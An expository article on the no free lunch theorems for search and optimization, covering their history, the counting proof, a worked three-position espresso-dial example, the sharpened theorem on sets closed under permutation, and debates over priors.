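# No free lunch theorems and the limits of general-purpose optimization

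## Black-box search and the question the theorems answer

The no free lunch theorems are a family of mathematical results about search and learning, the first of them from the 1990s. They address whether any search method can be better than another before anyone knows anything about the problem. Searching here means looking through a set of options for a good one, such as a short delivery route or a strong bridge design. Averaged over all possible problems, every search method does equally well, including picking options at random. This is surprising because engineers and scientists hand much of their searching to general-purpose programs, and it seems obvious that some of these programs must be better than others. Parallel results hold for programs that learn from examples.

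### Tuning a machine without a manual

Suppose someone buys an espresso machine with three unmarked dials, each with ten positions. The owner picks a setting, makes a cup, gives it a mark from 0 to 9 and tries another setting. The 1,000 possible settings form the *search space*, X, the set of candidate solutions. The rule that gives each setting its mark is the *objective function*, f, which maps X to a set of values Y, here the ten marks. The owner wants to maximise f. Someone who wanted the machine to use less electricity would minimise a different f, but the theory is the same for both. Many authors call f a "cost function" or "fitness function".

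Each way of assigning marks to settings is a separate objective function, and so a separate problem. With ten possible marks for each of 1,000 settings, there are 10^1000 possible machines. In general the number is |Y|^|X|, the number of values raised to the power of the number of candidates. David Wolpert and William Macready keep both sets finite in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), the best-known paper on the subject. This restriction matters little in practice, since a digital computer stores each number in a finite number of bits.

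The owner is doing *black-box search*, which learns about f only by evaluating it at chosen points. Opening the casing and tracing the pipes is not allowed. In *On the Futility of Blind Search* (1996), the computer scientist Joseph Culberson illustrated this with a scene from the film *UHF*. A blind man on a park bench gives a Rubik's cube a random twist, holds it up to a friend, asks "Is this it?", hears "Nah" and twists again. The espresso drinker learns a little more than yes or no from each trial, but also has only the trials to learn from. This restriction excludes some well-known methods, such as branch and bound, which builds a solution piece by piece and drops a partial solution once it looks too costly. Wolpert and Macready leave branch and bound aside because it relies on the cost of partial solutions.

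A search algorithm is a rule that takes the record so far (the settings tried and their marks) and returns the next setting to try. Hill climbing tries the neighbours of the current setting and moves to the best of them. Simulated annealing, which imitates the cooling of a metal, sometimes accepts a worse setting, but less often as the run goes on. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of settings and produce new ones from the fitter members by recombination and mutation. Choosing settings at random also fits the definition. A *non-repeating algorithm* is one that never evaluates the same setting twice, or whose repeats are not counted.

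Comparing algorithms requires a *performance measure*, which can be any score that depends only on the sequence of values an algorithm has collected. Examples are the best mark among the first twenty cups and the number of cups until the first 9. Every cup tasted counts as an evaluation, but the time the owner spends thinking between cups is ignored. A setting in the middle of the dials has six neighbours, one click either way on each dial, so a hill climber that tastes them all has used seven evaluations before its first move. Thomas English (1996), in *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers*, pointed out a further assumption that most readers overlook: the algorithms differ only in which points they sample, and whatever happens to the sample afterwards is the same for all of them.

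The last term is the *prior over problems*, P(f), the probability that each objective function is the one at hand. An owner who believes that neighbouring settings usually taste alike has a prior that favours smooth functions. A uniform prior gives each of the 10^1000 machines the same probability. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains why it makes sense to use probabilities even when the programmer has f written down in full. His example is the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A programmer who has the complete table of distances may still run the same algorithm as on any other such table, and so behaves exactly like someone who knows only that f is *some* travelling salesman problem.

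### The claim and its two conditions

The central claim is that all search algorithms have the same average performance over all possible objective functions, by any performance measure, if one counts only distinct evaluations.

Among all the machines that would have produced the same marks at the first twenty settings, every mark from 0 to 9 appears equally often at each untried setting, so the record doesn't help the owner choose which setting to try next.

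Wolpert and Macready illustrate the result with hill climbing and hill descending. Averaged over all possible functions, hill climbing is no better at finding a maximum than hill descending or random search. Any advantage an algorithm has on one class of functions is offset by worse performance on the rest. Two algorithms can still win on different numbers of functions, because the margins also count. *Fundamental Limitations on Search Algorithms* (Radcliffe and Surry, 1995) works through a case with eight functions, in which one method finds the minimum sooner on three of them and the other on two. The second method wins by larger margins, so the totals are equal.

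Both conditions matter, but many real programs violate the first by going back to points they have already evaluated. Wolpert and Macready replace each such program with a version that skips duplicates, and argue that the distinct evaluations usually account for most of the real effort. Radcliffe and Surry thought that their colleagues had treated revisiting as a "trivial technicality". Programs revisit points for a reason, since storing every earlier point takes memory and checking against them takes time. Two programs that waste different amounts of effort on repeats can therefore differ even on average over all functions. A program that records the points it has tried will do better than one that forgets them, provided that keeping the record takes less effort than the repeats it prevents. Radcliffe and Surry give the example of barring duplicates from the population of a genetic algorithm,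 the most familiar kind of evolutionary algorithm, which could in principle help whatever the problem. So some improvement is possible without any knowledge of the problem, but it comes only from wasting less effort on repeats.

The same condition excludes one measure that breeders would care about, the quality of the current generation. An algorithm that keeps reusing its fittest points will have a better current generation than one that keeps reusing its worst, and this doesn't contradict the theorems. Wolpert and Macready applied this point to natural selection in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, the 1995 report in which they first presented the result. They used a deliberately crude picture in which selection climbs a fitness function that never changes. Because people see only the current generation of living things, they argued, its quality is no evidence that selection is an effective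 way to search. Breeding only the least fit might have been better at finding the extremes, and they noted that nobody has run the experiment. This seems right as a point about what the evidence supports, but it depends on the assumption of unchanging fitness, which the report itself calls unrealistic.

The second condition, averaging over all functions, gives every function the same weight, which is the same as assuming a uniform prior. Nearly all of the 10^1000 machines are nothing like a machine that anyone would build. Their marks follow no pattern across the settings, and a click of one dial can turn the best cup into the worst. Wolpert and Macready grant that no practitioner faces a uniform prior. Everyone in the dispute over the theorems accepts this, and they disagree mostly about what follows from it.

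### From Hume to 1997

The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised the worry behind the theorems in 1739–40, when he argued that, however often we have seen two things go together, we have no reason to infer anything about cases beyond our experience. On his website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, Martin Sewell traces the idea from Hume through Tom Mitchell, who argued in 1980 that learning without any bias is futile, to the formal results of the 1990s. Wolpert also describes the first theorems as formalizing concerns that go back at least to Hume.

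Those first theorems were about learning. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that better-than-guessing performance in some learning situations must be offset by an equal amount of worse-than-guessing performance in others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, gave the more general treatment, which compares learners by their errors on inputs that were not among their examples. Schaffer's paper appeared two years earlier, but Wolpert later said that it built on a preprint of his.

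The step from learning to search came when researchers were very enthusiastic about methods that borrowed from nature. Genetic algorithms and their relatives imitated natural selection, and simulated annealing imitated physics. By the mid-1990s researchers had reported impressive results with both on hard practical problems, but the theory lagged behind. Culberson recalls that people often touted genetic algorithms as needing no prior knowledge, and that the early conferences were full of papers claiming to show that one way of recombining candidates was better than another, without qualification. The usual evidence was some general analysis plus experiments on a chosen set of test problems.

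In their 1995 report, Wolpert and Macready, then both at the Santa Fe Institute, complained that researchers were applying the same algorithms with little or no change to almost any objective function. They wrote that this "blind faith" was rarely justified. An algorithm performs only as well as the knowledge of the objective function that someone has put into it. The theorems take their name from the report's statement that there are no "free lunches" for effective optimization.

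Radcliffe and Surry reached the same conclusion later that year by studying *representation*, the way a program encodes its candidates. In the espresso example, imagine rewiring the machine to shuffle which cup each combination of dial positions produces. Radcliffe and Surry proved that all non-repeating algorithms perform identically when averaged over every possible rewiring, and the result about all functions follows as a corollary. They concluded that the search for universal algorithms or representations was futile. Their practical advice still sounds sensible. Researchers should stop refining algorithms on one small fixed set of test problems. They should instead specify a class of problems, refine the algorithm on a few random members, and make comparisons on different random members of the same class.

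The 1997 paper put the result in the form most people now cite. It extended the theorem to objective functions that change during the search, and gave a geometric account of what it means for an algorithm to suit a class of problems. It also warned that comparisons of algorithms on a few sample problems are "of limited utility" as a guide to other problems. According to Wolpert, the paper had more than 10,000 citations by the summer of 2020.

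### Why people disagree about them

The mathematics is not in dispute, at least in the finite setting. Still, in *No Free Lunch*, a commentary on the 1997 paper, Charlie Strauss and Vijay Balasubramanian count the theorems among the most misunderstood and "absolutely infuriating" in science. Their own explanation shows why. They correctly point out that if a new algorithm beats its rivals on a benchmark, it must do worse than them on average over all the problems outside the benchmark. They conclude that demonstrating a better algorithm really proves it worse, but that follows only for someone who cares equally about every problem outside the benchmark, including the astronomically many that consist of noise.

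That objection is nearly as old as the theorems. In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995), Rao, Gordon and Spears accepted Schaffer's law but replied that it adds up performance over all possible targets without accounting for how probable each one is, and that such a sum is relevant only in a "uniformly random universe". Stefan Droste, Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener made the same complaint about search in 1998, arguing that the scenario behind the theorem does not model real optimization. Culberson accepted the theorem but thought its restrictions much weaker than those computer scientists already believed in from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

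Wolpert and Macready argued in 1995 that although the real P(f) is not uniform, it need not favour anyone's preferred algorithm and might as easily work against it. In their view, the only legitimate way to defend an algorithm is to argue for a particular P(f) and then show that the algorithm suits it. Wolpert has since added that the theorems use a uniform prior as a tool for proving results about other priors, not as a recommendation. How much a practitioner has to know remains in dispute. Hardly anyone can write down the P(f) of the problems they meet, yet some general-purpose methods keep working on them. Critics take that record as evidence that real problems tend to suit such methods. Wolpert regards the inference from past success to future success as another assumption about P(f).

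## The theorem for search: statement, proof and a worked example

Wolpert and Macready give the exact form of the tie in Theorem 1 of their 1997 paper. Let A and B be two non-repeating algorithms, let m be a number of evaluations, and let d be any sequence of m values, such as the marks 3, 7, 7 for the first three cups from the espresso machine. Then

Σ_f P(d | f, m, A) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, B)

The sum runs over all |Y|^|X| objective functions, and P(d | f, m, A) is the probability that A produces exactly the sequence d in its first m evaluations of f. A deterministic algorithm either produces d on a given f or doesn't, so every term is 1 or 0. The left side then counts the functions on which A produces d, the right side counts those on which B does, and the two counts are equal.

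A performance measure is a score computed from d, so the formula implies that A and B tie on performance too. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the theorem this way: for every score k, A scores exactly k on as many functions as B does. This is stronger than a tie between averages, since the two algorithms also have the same median score, the same worst score and the same number of failures. For any function on which A does well, there is some function on which B gets the same score.

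### Proof by counting

Take any algorithm A and any sequence of values y1, y2, …, ym. On how many functions does A produce this sequence?

Before its first evaluation, A has no information about f, so its first point, x1, is the same for every f. Equally many functions give x1 each value in Y, so a fraction 1/|Y| of them give it the value y1. We discard the others.

A has the same record on every remaining function, which is that x1 has the value y1, so it chooses the same second point, x2, on all of them. Together, these functions include every possible combination of values at the other points. They therefore divide equally again according to their value at x2, and a fraction 1/|Y| of them have the value y2 there. A cleverer rule might have picked a different second point, but the functions divide equally there too.

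Each further evaluation divides the number of remaining functions by |Y|. After m evaluations, |Y|^(|X|−m) functions remain. This number depends on |X|, |Y| and m but not on A, which completes the proof. In the espresso example, exactly 10^980 of the 10^1000 machines produce any given list of twenty marks, whichever settings the owner tries and in whatever order.

The second step uses both conditions of the theorem. If A went back to x1, the value there would already be fixed, and the functions would not divide at all. If some functions were missing from the set, the rest might divide unequally, and A could do better by choosing a point where good values are more common. Some smaller sets still divide equally enough for a tie; the next section identifies them. Fixing the random seed makes a randomised algorithm deterministic, so the count applies for every seed and therefore also for the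 average over seeds.

Wolpert and Macready prove the theorem by induction on m. They split the sum over functions into the values at points already visited and the values everywhere else, which gives the same factor of 1/|Y| at each step. Köppen raised technical points about this proof in an earlier paper, and after some discussion Köppen, Wolpert and Macready (2001) published a simpler version.

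Culberson has a shorter argument, which may be the easiest to remember. Suppose an adversary inside the black box makes up the function as the algorithm runs. The adversary chooses a value uniformly at random for each new point the algorithm evaluates, and repeats the earlier value if the algorithm returns to an old point. The values don't depend on which points the algorithm chooses, so no method of choosing points can improve them. By the end, the adversary has picked a function with equal probability from all functions, so the algorithm's expected performance is the average in the theorem.

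The same argument works if the adversary never uses a value twice, so that exactly one point is best. Culberson uses this to show how little of the search space any algorithm can cover. There are 2^n strings of n bits, and for a fraction t/2^n of the functions, the best string is among the first t that the algorithm tries. For strings of 100 bits and a million evaluations, that is about one function in 10^24.

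### Three settings, eight machines

A smaller machine makes the theorem easy to check by hand. It has one dial with three positions, X = {a, b, c}, and its coffee is either good (1) or bad (0), so Y = {0, 1}. There are 2^3 = 8 possible machines.

Two algorithms search the positions a, b and c. The *adaptive* algorithm tries a first, then b if a is good and c otherwise. The *fixed* algorithm tries c and then b, whatever it finds. Each tries the remaining position last.

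| f(a), f(b), f(c) | Adaptive: first two values | Fixed: first two values | Adaptive: evaluations to first 1 | Fixed: evaluations to first 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | never | never |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
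| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each pair of values turns up on 2^(3−2) = 2 functions in both columns, as the formula predicts. The pair 0, 1 comes from the second and fourth machines under the adaptive algorithm, and from the third and seventh under the fixed one. Each algorithm finds a good cup within two evaluations on 6 of the 8 machines. The adaptive algorithm fails on the first and third machines, and the fixed one fails on the first and fifth.

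Adapting gained nothing because the first cup carries no information about the others. Four of the eight machines make good coffee at a. Of those four, two also make it at b and two at c, so the choice between b and c cannot matter on average.

Hill climbing ties with hill descending for the same reason. Suppose the owner of the large machine is looking for a 9. Of all the possible machines that match the record so far, exactly a tenth give a 9 at the next untried setting, whether that setting is near the best cup so far or near the worst. Hill climbing easily beats hill descending on machines whose marks form a smooth hill, but for every machine on which the marks keep rising past the best cup, there are others with the same record on which they drop sharply.

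### How long the search takes

All algorithms take the same time on average, and one can work out how long that is. Let n be the number of points that count as solutions. Igel and Toussaint give the mean number of evaluations before a non-repeating algorithm hits one of them, averaged over all functions with exactly n solutions, as

(|X| + 1) / (n + 1)

If the algorithm runs until it has visited every point, it produces a list of |X| values in the order it met them. Averaged over these functions, the n solutions are equally likely to occupy any n places in the list. They divide the other |X| − n places into n + 1 stretches, some perhaps empty, and by symmetry every stretch has the same average length, (|X| − n)/(n + 1). To reach the first solution, the algorithm has to get through the first stretch and then take one more step, so it needs (|X| − n)/(n + 1) + 1 = (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) steps on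 average.

The formula gives an average of 4/2 = 2 evaluations for the three machines with a single good position. This matches the table, where the adaptive and fixed algorithms both take 1, 2 and 3 evaluations on these machines, but in different orders.

If only one of the 1,000 settings on the large espresso machine is a solution, any method needs 500.5 cups on average to find it. With nine solutions, it needs about 100 to find one. If the marks were random, though, roughly a hundred settings would earn a 9, and any method would find one after about ten cups. So even though all algorithms tie, the average function is easy for all of them when a tenth of the points are good enough, and hard only when the searcher insists on a rare value.

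When every algorithm gives the same answer, we can derive results like these from the simplest one. Wolpert and Macready ask what fraction of functions would lead a particular evolutionary algorithm to collect a given tally of values. The fraction is the same for a program that visits the points in a fixed order, and for that program we can find it by counting arrangements. If the tally contains value i exactly c_i times, the fraction is m!/(c_1! c_2! …) divided by |Y|^m.

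They also turn the theorem into a minimum standard for real programs. Averaged over all espresso machines, the probability that m cups include no 9 is 0.9^m, or about 12% after twenty cups. If a program's best mark improves no faster than that, it is doing only as well as expected on a random function, and there is little reason to call it well suited to the problem. A stricter test compares the program with random search on the actual function. Wolpert and Macready show that the probability of random search ending with a best value worse than a given level equals the fraction of all deterministic algorithms that would do so. Comparing a program with random search on a problem therefore also shows how it ranks among those algorithms on that problem.

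### Performance as alignment

Theorem 1 weights all functions equally. The formula behind it works for any prior over problems, and it is arguably the more useful result, since it explains how an algorithm can be good at all. If the prior is P(f), the probability that A collects the sequence d is

P(d | m, A) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, A) P(f)

This is the ordinary rule for averaging over an unknown. It assumes only that the choice of algorithm does not affect which problem comes up. The probability of a particular score is the sum of the probabilities of all sequences that give that score.

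The right-hand side combines two lists of numbers, each with one entry per function. The vector v records how likely A is to get the result in question on each f, and the vector p contains the prior P(f), so v holds everything relevant about the algorithm and p everything about the world. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives the *inner product* of the two vectors, v·p, which is large when v has its large entries where p does. Wolpert describes this as the algorithm being "aligned" with P(f).

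For the small machine and the result "finds a 1 within two evaluations", the adaptive algorithm's vector, in the order of the table, is (0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the fixed algorithm's is (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1). If every machine has probability 1/8, both inner products are 6/8. If the owner learns that half of all machines make good coffee only at a, and that the other seven kinds are equally common, the fifth entry of p becomes 1/2 and the others become 1/14. The adaptive algorithm then succeeds with probability 1/2 + 5/14, about 86%, and the fixed one with probability 6/14, about 43%. The adaptive algorithm does better because it happens to start at a, where this manufacturer's good coffee usually is.

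Wolpert and Macready also interpret the theorem geometrically. Each function is one axis of a space, so eight functions need eight dimensions (their diagram uses three). The uniform prior gives all functions the same probability, so it lies along the diagonal, the direction (1, 1, …, 1). For a particular sequence of values, each deterministic algorithm has a vector with a one for every function on which it produces that sequence and a zero for every other function. By Theorem 1, the number of ones is the same for every algorithm, so the vectors all have the same length and make the same angle with the diagonal, which places them on a cone around it. In the small example, each pair of values gives a vector with two ones among eight entries, and the angle is 60 degrees. The uniform prior is equally close to all these vectors, which is the no free lunch theorem. If the prior lies off the diagonal,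 it is closer to some vectors than to others, and the best algorithm for producing the sequence is the one whose vector has the largest inner product with the prior.

Only some vectors on the cone correspond to an algorithm. There are 28 ways to place two ones among eight entries, but only six of them describe an algorithm that sees a 0 and then a 1, one for each choice of first and second point. So even someone who knows P(f) exactly may find no algorithm that fits it closely.

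In principle, one could use the formula to design an algorithm by writing down P(f) and solving for the algorithm with the largest inner product, but Wolpert and Macready concede that both steps are often difficult. They suggest that years of research on the travelling salesman problem have produced algorithms aligned with a P(f) that nobody has written out. In some fields researchers do write one out, using Markov random fields, which are models from statistical physics that give each function a probability according to how its neighbouring values fit together. The vectors can also be used to measure how similar two algorithms are, by comparing how they perform on the functions that P(f) makes likely. Two programs with quite different code could perform almost identically on one class of problems and very differently on another.

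### Objective functions that change

Wolpert and Macready's Theorem 2 extends the result to functions that change during the search, as the espresso machine's might if a little limescale built up in its boiler after every cup. The initial function is fixed, and before each later evaluation a rule transforms the current function into another. Averaged over all such rules, every algorithm performs equally, whether one scores each point by its value when the algorithm sampled it or by its value at the end. The first evaluation is excluded, because the initial function is fixed and some algorithms start at a better point. The rules must also be reversible, so that no two functions turn into the same one. Otherwise the functions could move towards a set that suits some algorithms better than others.

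This tie is more fragile than the one for fixed functions, because it depends on averaging over all the ways a function can change. Suppose the values lie along a line and all shift one place to the right between evaluations. An algorithm that also moves one place to the right each time will get the same value forever, whatever the initial function was. Other algorithms have no such guarantee, so under this kind of change the algorithms' results differ even when averaged over all initial functions.

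### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not cover programs that evaluate the same point more than once, and an elaborate program that revisits many points can do worse than a simple loop. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that a randomly chosen order of visiting every point once can be expected to equal or beat a randomly chosen algorithm that revisits points, under any sensible performance measure and for any distribution over any set of functions. An algorithm can avoid repeats without recording every earlier point, since a plain sweep through the points only needs to track its current position. Culberson adds that a sweep from a random starting point finds a single best point as quickly, on average, as visiting the points in random order.

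The theorem also doesn't cover running time. Two programs can need the same number of evaluations while one takes a thousand times as long to choose each point. That difference hardly matters if each evaluation is a day-long laboratory test, but it can be decisive if each takes a microsecond.

A larger omission is any method that uses the problem's internal structure. Suppose branch and bound is looking for the shortest tour of twenty cities. If the first five cities already make the route longer than the best complete tour found so far, the program can drop all 15! tours that begin that way, about 1.3 trillion, without evaluating any of them. This works because a tour's length is a sum of distances and adding cities never makes a route shorter, facts that a black box would not reveal. The proof above fails for such a program because these facts constrain the values at unvisited points.

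Methods built on language models raise the question of how much knowledge of the problem an optimizer needs to escape the theorem. In *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026), a language model proposes the structure of a solution and a separate solver tunes its numbers. The paper accepts that the theorem rules out a universal optimizer, but lists several features that place its method outside strict black-box search. The model receives structured feedback as well as scores, and its training gives it prior expectations. Separating structure from numbers also reformulates the search space, and the steps use different amounts of resources.

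Only the feedback and the unequal costs break the theorem's conditions. Expectations from training are a bias towards some functions, which the inner-product formula already covers, and recasting the search space doesn't change the average over all functions. These two can still help a great deal, but only on problems that suit them. This is consistent with the paper's account of its results, in which the method does better when a good structure resembles the training data and leaves something worth tuning, and ties when tuning gains little.

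### Head-to-head differences

Even where the theorem holds in full, two algorithms with equal averages can differ in how often they win and by how much. The last two columns of the table show the same pattern as Radcliffe and Surry's case, in which one algorithm wins less often but by more. The adaptive algorithm needs two fewer evaluations than the fixed one on the fifth machine and one fewer on the seventh, while the fixed algorithm needs one fewer on each of three other machines.

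Wolpert and Macready call this a *head-to-head minimax distinction*, meaning that for some margin, A beats B by that much on at least one function, but B never beats A by that much. They prove that such pairs exist with their own example, which has three points and three values. They also prove that the asymmetry can't arise when the two algorithms visit no points in common, as two hill climbers might if they start far apart. That can't happen in the dial example, because any two samples of two positions out of three must overlap.

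This comparison doesn't rank the algorithms, though someone who wants to avoid falling far behind a rival might use it to choose the adaptive algorithm over the fixed one without any assumption about P(f). A third algorithm for the small machine, which tries b, then a, then c, shows why. The fixed algorithm beats the third by two evaluations when only c is good, and never loses to it by more than one. But the third beats the adaptive algorithm by two when only b is good, and never loses to it by more than one. By this standard the adaptive algorithm is preferable to the fixed one, the fixed one to the third, and the third to the adaptive one, so the choice depends on which rival one has in mind.

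It is unclear how common these distinctions are among algorithms that people actually use. In 1997 Wolpert and Macready could not say what conditions produce them, or how large they tend to be. In 2020 Wolpert still listed them as a subject for future research, and speculated that they might one day justify some of the rules of thumb that almost everyone uses.

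## Closure under permutation: exactly when all search algorithms tie

Search algorithms can tie on a set smaller than that of all possible functions. The adaptive and fixed algorithms also tied on just the three small machines that make good coffee at only one position, and any other non-repeating algorithm would tie with them. If we write the values at a, b and c in order, the three machines are 100, 010 and 001. Each is a rearrangement of the others, and rearranging the values of any of them always gives one of the three.

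A permutation σ relabels the points of the search space X and turns a function f into a new function, σf, which gives the point σ(x) the value that f gave to x. A set of functions F is *closed under permutation* if it contains σf for every f in F and every σ. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that when all functions in F are equally probable, all non-repeating algorithms have the same average performance on F, by every performance measure, if and only if F is closed under permutation. This result is called the *sharpened* no free lunch theorem. The set of all functions is closed, so the original theorem is a special case.

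### Proof in both directions

*Reinterpreting No Free Lunch* (Rowe, Vose and Wright, 2009) builds the proof on two facts about algorithms that run until they have visited every point. First, an algorithm never produces the same complete list of values on two different functions. Anyone who knows the algorithm can work out the function from the list, since the first point is known, its value determines the second point, and so on. Second, for any algorithm and any complete list, there is a function on which the algorithm produces that list. This function gives each point the algorithm picks the next value on the list.

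Suppose that F is closed and that algorithm A produces the list L on some f in F. Algorithm B produces L on some function h. L contains every value of f and every value of h, so the two functions take the same values the same number of times. So h is a rearrangement of f and belongs to F. B therefore produces every list on F that A does, and the same argument works with A and B exchanged. Since the two algorithms produce the same collection of lists, every score computed from the lists has the same average for both. A run that stops early produces the beginning of a complete list, so shorter runs tie as well.

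Now suppose that F is not closed, so that it contains f but lacks some rearrangement g = σf. Let A visit the points in a fixed order, producing the list L on f. Let B visit the relabelled points σ(x) in the same order, so that it produces L on g and, by the first fact, on no other function. Let the performance measure be one for the list L and zero for any other list. Then A scores one on f and B scores zero on every function in F, so the two algorithms do not tie. This measure is impractical, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a more sensible one would separate the two algorithms.

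The simplest closed sets consist of one function and all its rearrangements. Searching one of these is like turning over cards from a shuffled deck. A player who has turned over some cards knows which ones remain but not where they lie, so it makes no difference which card they turn over next, and the twentieth card is, on average, as good as the first.

### A dial that never makes the coffee worse

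Suppose the maker of the small machine guarantees that turning the dial from a towards c never makes the coffee worse. Only four of the eight machines fit this description: 000, 001, 011 and 111. The fixed algorithm starts at c, so it needs only one evaluation on each of the three machines that can make good coffee. The adaptive algorithm starts at a and needs two evaluations on 001, two on 011 and one on 111.

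The set isn't closed, because it contains 001 but not 100, which results from swapping a and c. It also lacks 010, 101 and 110. On these four missing machines, starting at a succeeds immediately three times and starting at c once, the reverse of the result on the original set. Whitley and Watson, in *Complexity Theory and the No Free Lunch Theorem*, state the general rule that an algorithm that leads another on some set of functions must fall behind by the same total on the functions needed to close the set.

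*Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold* (Streeter, 2003) gives an equivalent condition that doesn't involve permutations. All algorithms tie exactly when, whatever the record so far, every unvisited point has the same probability of taking each value. The monotone dial fails this condition before the first cup, since the probability of good coffee is 1/4 at a and 3/4 at c. When the condition holds, the record can still change the owner's expectations for the remaining points, but it changes them all equally.

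This is a strong assumption, as Streeter's examples from genetic algorithms show. It implies that two candidates that share 98% of their genes differ in fitness by as much, on average, as two that share 2%. It also implies that if 1,000 sampled strings with one pattern have an average fitness of 0.7, and 1,000 with another pattern have an average of 0.3, the gap is a coincidence. The next string with the first pattern is no more likely to score well than the next with the second. Streeter concludes that anyone who rejects such assumptions has grounds for ignoring the theorem.

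### Histograms and unequal probabilities

The sharpened theorem still gives every function in the set the same probability. To drop that requirement, we need the *histogram* of a function, which records how many points take each value. The histogram of 001 has two 0s and one 1. All the functions with a given histogram form a *basis class*. The small machine has four of them:

- 000
- 001, 010 and 100
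- 011, 101 and 110
- 111

A basis class is the smallest closed set that contains any of its members, and every closed set is a union of basis classes.

Basis classes vary greatly in size. The function that counts the 1s in a three-bit string takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 on one, three, three and one strings respectively, so its class has 8!/(1!·3!·3!·1!) = 1,120 members. On the large espresso machine, the class in which each mark appears 100 times has about 10^988 members, while the class with a single 9 and 999 zeros has only 1,000. Researchers call the functions in the smaller class needles in a haystack. Whitley and Watson credit English with noticing that algorithms tie on such functions. As they point out, each one has a very short description, the position of the needle, so algorithms can tie on simple functions as well as on noise.

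Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, extended the theorem to any prior P(f) over problems, and Streeter proved the same result independently. All algorithms tie under P(f) if and only if any two functions with the same histogram of values are equally probable. The prior may still favour some histograms over others.

If P(f) is constant within each basis class, all algorithms tie in each class by the sharpened theorem, so they also tie in the weighted sum over classes. If f and g have the same histogram but different probabilities, then under the measure that rewards a single list, A scores P(f) on average and B scores P(g), so they do not tie.

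The owner can therefore know a good deal about the machine and still have no reason to prefer one algorithm over another. Suppose 90% of small machines make good coffee at exactly one position, with all three positions equally likely, and the other 10% never make it. All algorithms tie under this prior. The manufacturer in the last section broke the tie by making 100 seven times as likely as 010 or 001.

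English had earlier shown that algorithms tie when the values at different points are independent and follow the same distribution. Igel and Toussaint's weaker condition, which statisticians call exchangeability, doesn't require independence. For example, the algorithms tie on the machines with one good position, even though the values there are not independent, because if the good position is a, it can't be b or c.

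### How rare closed sets are

Since every closed set is a union of basis classes, counting closed sets is easy. With four points and two values, a function can have zero, one, two, three or four 1s, which gives five basis classes. Any non-empty selection of the five forms a closed set, so there are 2^5 − 1 = 31 of them. The 16 functions have 2^16 − 1 = 65,535 non-empty subsets, so about one subset in 2,100 is closed. The general formula for this fraction comes from *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold* (Igel and Toussaint, 2003):

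(2^C − 1) / (2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1)

Here C is the number of histograms, (|X| + |Y| − 1)! / (|X|! (|Y| − 1)!). The fraction shrinks very quickly as the search space grows.

| Points | Values | Histograms | Closed sets | Non-empty subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 15 | 255 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 31 | 65,535 |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | 511 | about 10^77 |

Igel and Toussaint inferred that the theorem almost certainly doesn't apply to a randomly chosen subset of the possible functions. But nobody picks problems that way. Whitley and Watson reply that under such a random draw *any* particular set has a vanishingly small probability, including whatever set of applications one cares about. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, makes the same objection to the 2004 paper's argument that a randomly chosen prior satisfies the condition for a tie with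 probability zero. The objection seems right to me as far as it goes, since the counts show that few sets produce an exact tie, but not which sets people meet in practice.

Igel and Toussaint asked whether the sets closed under permutation might be the ones that matter, and answered with a second argument, about neighbouring points.

### Limits on steepness and on peaks

In most real search spaces, some points are neighbours, such as two settings one click apart, and people expect the objective function to give neighbours similar values. A permutation needn't preserve this similarity, since it can put any two points side by side.

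Suppose a set contains only functions whose values differ by at most 3 between neighboring inputs, and at least one of these functions takes both the values 0 and 9. Its values can be rearranged so that the 0 and the 9 fall on neighboring inputs. The new function has the same histogram but breaks the limit, so the set isn't closed under permutation. The same argument works for any limit on steepness that is smaller than the largest difference between two values of a single function in the set.

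A limit on the number of local optima can also prevent a set from being closed under permutation. A local maximum, or peak, is a setting with a higher mark than all its neighbours, and researchers often use the number of peaks as a measure of difficulty. If a machine has 500 nines and 500 zeros that alternate like the squares of a three-dimensional chessboard, every 9 is a separate peak, and no arrangement of these marks has more. If the owner rules out the chessboard but allows some other arrangement of the same marks, the set of possible arrangements isn't closed. Igel and Toussaint give the equivalent example for strings of n bits, a function that depends only on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Flipping any bit changes its value, so it has 2^(n−1) local minima, the maximum possible.

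### How much difference a missing function makes

If a set of objective functions is not closed under permutation, the theorem guarantees only that some performance measure distinguishes some pair of algorithms. Igel and Toussaint call this the possibility of a "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch. Streeter concedes that the result doesn't show that any algorithm beats random search, or that the measure is one people would use.

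The tie on the closure limits how much two algorithms' average scores on F can differ. Suppose the closure of F contains N functions, F lacks k of them, and scores run from 0 to 1. Two algorithms have equal totals over the closure, so one algorithm's lead on F equals its deficit on the k missing functions, which is at most k. Its average lead on F is therefore at most k/(N − k). For the monotone dial, N is 8 and k is 4, so the limit is 1, and the actual gap between starting at c and starting at a is 1/2. If the owner of the large machine allows every function except one chessboard, the theorem no longer forces a tie, but the limit is about 10^−1000, so any advantage is negligible.

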